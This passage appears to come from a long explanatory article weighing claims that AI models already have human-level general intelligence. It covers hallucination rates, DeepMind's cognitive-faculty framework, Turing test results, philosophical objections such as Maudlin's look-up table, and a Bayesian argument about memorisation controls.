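A model with little knowledge can still have a low rate. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined when it lacked the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in that ranking, at 67%, and a net score of 43. These figures imply that, out of every 100 questions, it gave wrong answers to about 24 of the 33 it did not get right. A doctor who knows less but refers patients when unsure may be safer than one who knows more and bluffs, though a doctor who refers everyone is no use. Educated people bluff too, and giving them the same questions would show whether a rate of 50% is worse than theirs.

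Adding Astra's success at finding rules and Gemini 4 Argon's restraint to GPT-5's profile would combine results from three models and describe a system that doesn't exist. A new total would require testing one model in all ten domains, including new tests of vision and memory storage.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a rival scheme in March 2026. It starts with eight basic faculties:

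- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing how reliable one's own thinking is
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. The list has no separate entry for mathematics or for reading and writing. It treats most factual knowledge as part of memory, and it does not require a system to have every human sense. It does not count speed as a faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware, but the team still wants testers to measure it throughout.

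The larger difference is in the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues set pass marks, while DeepMind's team would rank a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The adults would do the same tasks with the same tools. The tasks would be private, and an independent group would check them and the results.

Equal access to tools matters because the team wants to test whole systems, including any built-in search or memory. With search on, a history quiz would measure how well a system looks things up, not what it remembers. Letting people search too would make the comparison fair, but the quiz still wouldn't test memory.

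So far the framework is a plan, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They announced the framework together with a public competition to build some of the missing tests.

They say a system has significant weaknesses if it scores below the human median on even one faculty. Most people would fit that description. If scores follow bell curves and scores on any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, close to the usual figure for mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A system slightly below the median on one faculty could therefore have an ordinary human profile, but a system that outscored 99% of people on memory for facts and almost nobody on learning would have an unusual one.

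## The argument that models already have general intelligence

An uneven profile of abilities does not by itself rule out general intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 essay in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argues that the best models already have it. The four work in philosophy, machine learning and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. They reason that models do the things that lead us to consider other people intelligent, so we should draw the same conclusion about models. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, add up scores for a list of abilities.

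### The premises

Johnson and a post on a philosophy blog, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, report the argument in detail. It has four premises:

1. General intelligence means having abilities in many areas and performing well in them. It comes in degrees, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but there are clear cases. Humans have it and a pocket calculator does not.
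2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. No person can do everything, and an octopus can control eight arms independently, which no human can.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads, and no single test decides the matter.
4. Current models show enough breadth and depth to support the same inference.

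Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This conditional claim is weaker than saying that a model matches an educated adult in every area. The second premise allows for large gaps, so GPT-5's score of zero for lasting memory would not refute the claim. In a comment on the blog post, David Duffy compares models' poor recall of earlier conversations to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that such a deficit would rule out general intelligence.

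For the fourth premise, the essay sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. The essay places models in the first two tiers. By late 2026 they had arguably reached part of the third by settling famous open problems in mathematics.

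### How GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test

The best-known evidence for the lowest tier is a Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the essay's Leon Bergen.)

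The questioner chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. Both tried to seem human. After up to five minutes, the questioner chose the one she thought was the person. If nobody could tell them apart, the AI system would win half the time. Some models had only brief instructions to convince the questioner that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also had a persona, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The results from 1,023 games were:

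| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Brief | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Brief | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Brief | 21% |

In a later version with 15-minute conversations, questioners chose GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time, so the result did not depend on hurrying them.

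The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving its reasoning, so the test mostly measured how human the model seemed. Questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that someone was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won partly by making human mistakes, which is not the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the people in the game might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given a persona to play too.

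The Turing test result is good evidence of fluent conversation but weak evidence of reasoning. The essay's argument depends more on the expert tier, because a model that could only chat would not solve olympiad problems. Several commenters nevertheless thought the argument depended on the Turing test.

### Recombined text, bodies and goals

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against the prediction that language models must fail on truly new problems. Critics make this prediction because they see the models as "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it.

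A milder version of the objection, raised in the Leiter Reports discussion among philosophers *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, is that models can interpolate, or fill in between known examples, but can't extrapolate beyond them. One commenter replied that this distinction is hard to apply when examples have many features. Suppose a model has seen 1,000 examples, each with 1,000 unrelated features. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the known range on any one feature, but only about a 14% chance of doing so on all of them. By that definition, most new examples would require extrapolation, including ordinary ones. It is more useful to ask which kinds of change make a model fail.

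Another objection is that models lack a world model, an inner representation of how things behave. The essay answers that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen under different circumstances. A person who knows that tea spills when a tray tips, and that a lid would prevent it, has a world model in this sense. Researchers can test for that ability, but the answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks understanding is more than correct prediction. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who writes good replies in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that the essay's definition conflicts with Searle's argument and that the essay doesn't address it.

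Another objection is that models need far more text than a child does to learn a language. The essay argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength plays as well as one who took a single year. This is right about skills a model already has but less convincing about new ones, because an educated person also has to learn unfamiliar jobs, and needing ten years for each would make them hard to employ. The relevant measure is how quickly a trained model learns something new. GPT-6 Astra did very well by this measure on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those lasted one session rather than months.

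The essay dismisses the objection that intelligence needs a body, calling it a bias in favour of humans. It argues that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter on the post, found this inconsistent because the essay defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those tasks involve movement.

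Hawking's case also gives the argument only limited support. He could walk, write and handle objects until his early twenties, so his life shows that an adult can remain brilliant without moving, but it doesn't show that someone who had never moved could become brilliant. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes this stronger objection, arguing that touch, movement and imitation in infancy are the basis for later abstract reasoning. That may be true of children, but whether a machine can learn to reason another way is still disputed. The best evidence on that question is how well models reason about physical situations.

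The paper concedes that models don't form independent goals. It compares a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and argues that intelligence does not require autonomy. Will Conner objects that a *generally* intelligent system might have to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the oracle example doesn't address this. His objection has some force for jobs in which nobody sets the tasks, but little for an examination or a diagnosis, where someone has already asked the question.

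### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues, in comments on both blogs, that good output does not establish intelligence, because the two are not the same thing. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, yet nobody would consider it intelligent. The philosopher Edward Feser likewise holds that behaviour cannot settle whether a system is intelligent.

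Maudlin's table shows that the essay's opening definition is inadequate, but it is a weaker objection to the inference. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. No real system can work this way, so the table cannot explain why a real system converses well. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant and that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being so large. His claim about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show.

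His other argument is better. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that skilled people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough. We know how people come to answer questions well and that engineers built models to produce humanlike text, so it is not bias to take that into account.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar point from psychology in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in *Nature*. They describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people in general. They also cite a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached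 the same verdict, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment and models gave confident answers.

In the news study, the difference in method was visible in the recorded confidence but not in the final verdicts. A difference that never affected any result, on any task, would matter to philosophers such as Feser but not to an employer or a patient.

### When general ability is the best explanation

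Wide training and general intelligence can both explain a model's performance, since training may produce general abilities. We expect school, which is also wide training, to give people abilities they can use elsewhere. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world. The explanation that does conflict with general intelligence is that models have learned a large collection of separate routines, each from similar problems and useless on anything else.

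High scores support general intelligence only if separate routines would have been unlikely to produce them. The probabilities below are invented:

| Result | Chance with general ability | Chance with separate routines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score on a familiar kind of exam | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| High score on new games without instructions | 70% | 5% | 14 |

Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model has general ability, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by the first ratio raises the chance to only 22%, and multiplying by the second as well raises it to 80%. But if the developer had trained the model on many similar games, separate routines might produce a high score 35% of the time instead of 5%, and the final chance would be 36%.

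The same calculation explains why an exam score is better evidence about a person than about a model. A person doesn't have time to practise on millions of problems, so separate routines are an unlikely explanation of her score. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that tests for people assume the test-taker has not memorised large parts of the internet. The essay arguing that models already have general intelligence is right that we credit people with intelligence on weaker evidence than we now have for models, but wrong to treat this as a double standard, because we already know a great deal about people before they take the test.

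Good controls can replace some of that background knowledge. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's proposal to borrow methods from research on babies and animals. The cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. More sums of the usual kind would not have revealed how he did it, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number.

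Unpublished games and unsolved problems are similar ways to control for memorization when testing language models, and the best models of late 2026 have done well on both. General ability now explains those results better than knowledge and familiar question types do, at least for reasoning in mathematics and in simple simulated worlds. For ordinary examinations, the two explanations still account for high scores about equally well.

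The reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues looks weaker after these results. In February 2026 they could dismiss AI's mathematical successes as recombined techniques applied to somewhat obscure problems, but the invariant subspace problem was hardly obscure, since specialists had known it for decades without solving it. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that depends on costs and how quickly firms adopt AI, as well as on what AI can do. Their complaint that models become unreliable outside familiar test conditions is harder to dismiss, since few studies have compared the newest models with people on long, untidy tasks.

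### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Better tests could settle that factual complaint, but other disagreements would remain even if both sides accepted every test result. For example, the authors and Conner agree that models don't set their own goals, but they disagree about whether general intelligence requires doing so.

The term "AGI" adds to the confusion. P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles*, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence" and which brings to mind robots from films. He also considers human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the essay's title could be yes in one sense and no in another. The essay does distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, but readers who see only the headline may miss the distinction.

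Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence itself. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it does not exist in machines or in nature. The essay sets this view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. That is reasonable for a short article, but the conclusion then holds only for people who accept that humans have general intelligence.

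Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a middle position. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments, and argue that no single scale can measure it because there is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. An AI system may therefore have outstanding general intelligence and still make mistakes that few humans would make. An excellent IQ score also does not justify assuming that the system can do anything else. By this reasoning, critics can't refute the essay by listing silly errors, but olympiad medals aren't enough to show that models have broad abilities.

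Even people who helped to popularise the term "AGI" apply different standards. In Musser, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first remark is not an objection to *human-level* intelligence, since a system can reach that level without surpassing an AI researcher. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text.

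Company leaders have been vaguer. After Astra's release in September 2026, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, so their claims can't be checked.

### Whether harder tests are fair

Supporters of the claim often complain that critics keep moving the standard. People once regarded chess as a high point of human intellect, for example, but stopped treating it as a test of general intelligence after computers mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat a quip attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that once something works, nobody calls it AI any more.

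Dropping chess as a test of intelligence was reasonable, though. People had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to play well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. Replacing a test is fair when a system passes it without the ability it was meant to measure. By the same reasoning, the Turing test deserves less weight now that prompting a model to adopt a persona can double its score.

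A replacement must also be something the people in the comparison can do. The ARC-AGI-3 games met this condition because members of the public could finish them. Perfect reliability and revolutionary discoveries do not meet it, and Johnson reports that the essay criticises industry leaders for demanding such things. A critic who rejects every result after seeing it, and never names one that would change her mind, is no longer testing the claim.

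Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the essay of lowering the standard for AGI by replacing an older idea, based on flexibility and reliability in new situations, with high benchmark scores. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The charge is partly fair, because an olympiad covers a narrow range of environments. But Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by what an agent achieves, not how it thinks, so their definition doesn't support the complaint about judging models by their behaviour.

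The next ARC test will require inventing new ideas. If ordinary educated adults can pass it and the best models can't, that will be good evidence that the models still lack something. If most adults fail too, the test's standard will be higher than human level, and a model's failure won't show much about whether it has reached human level.
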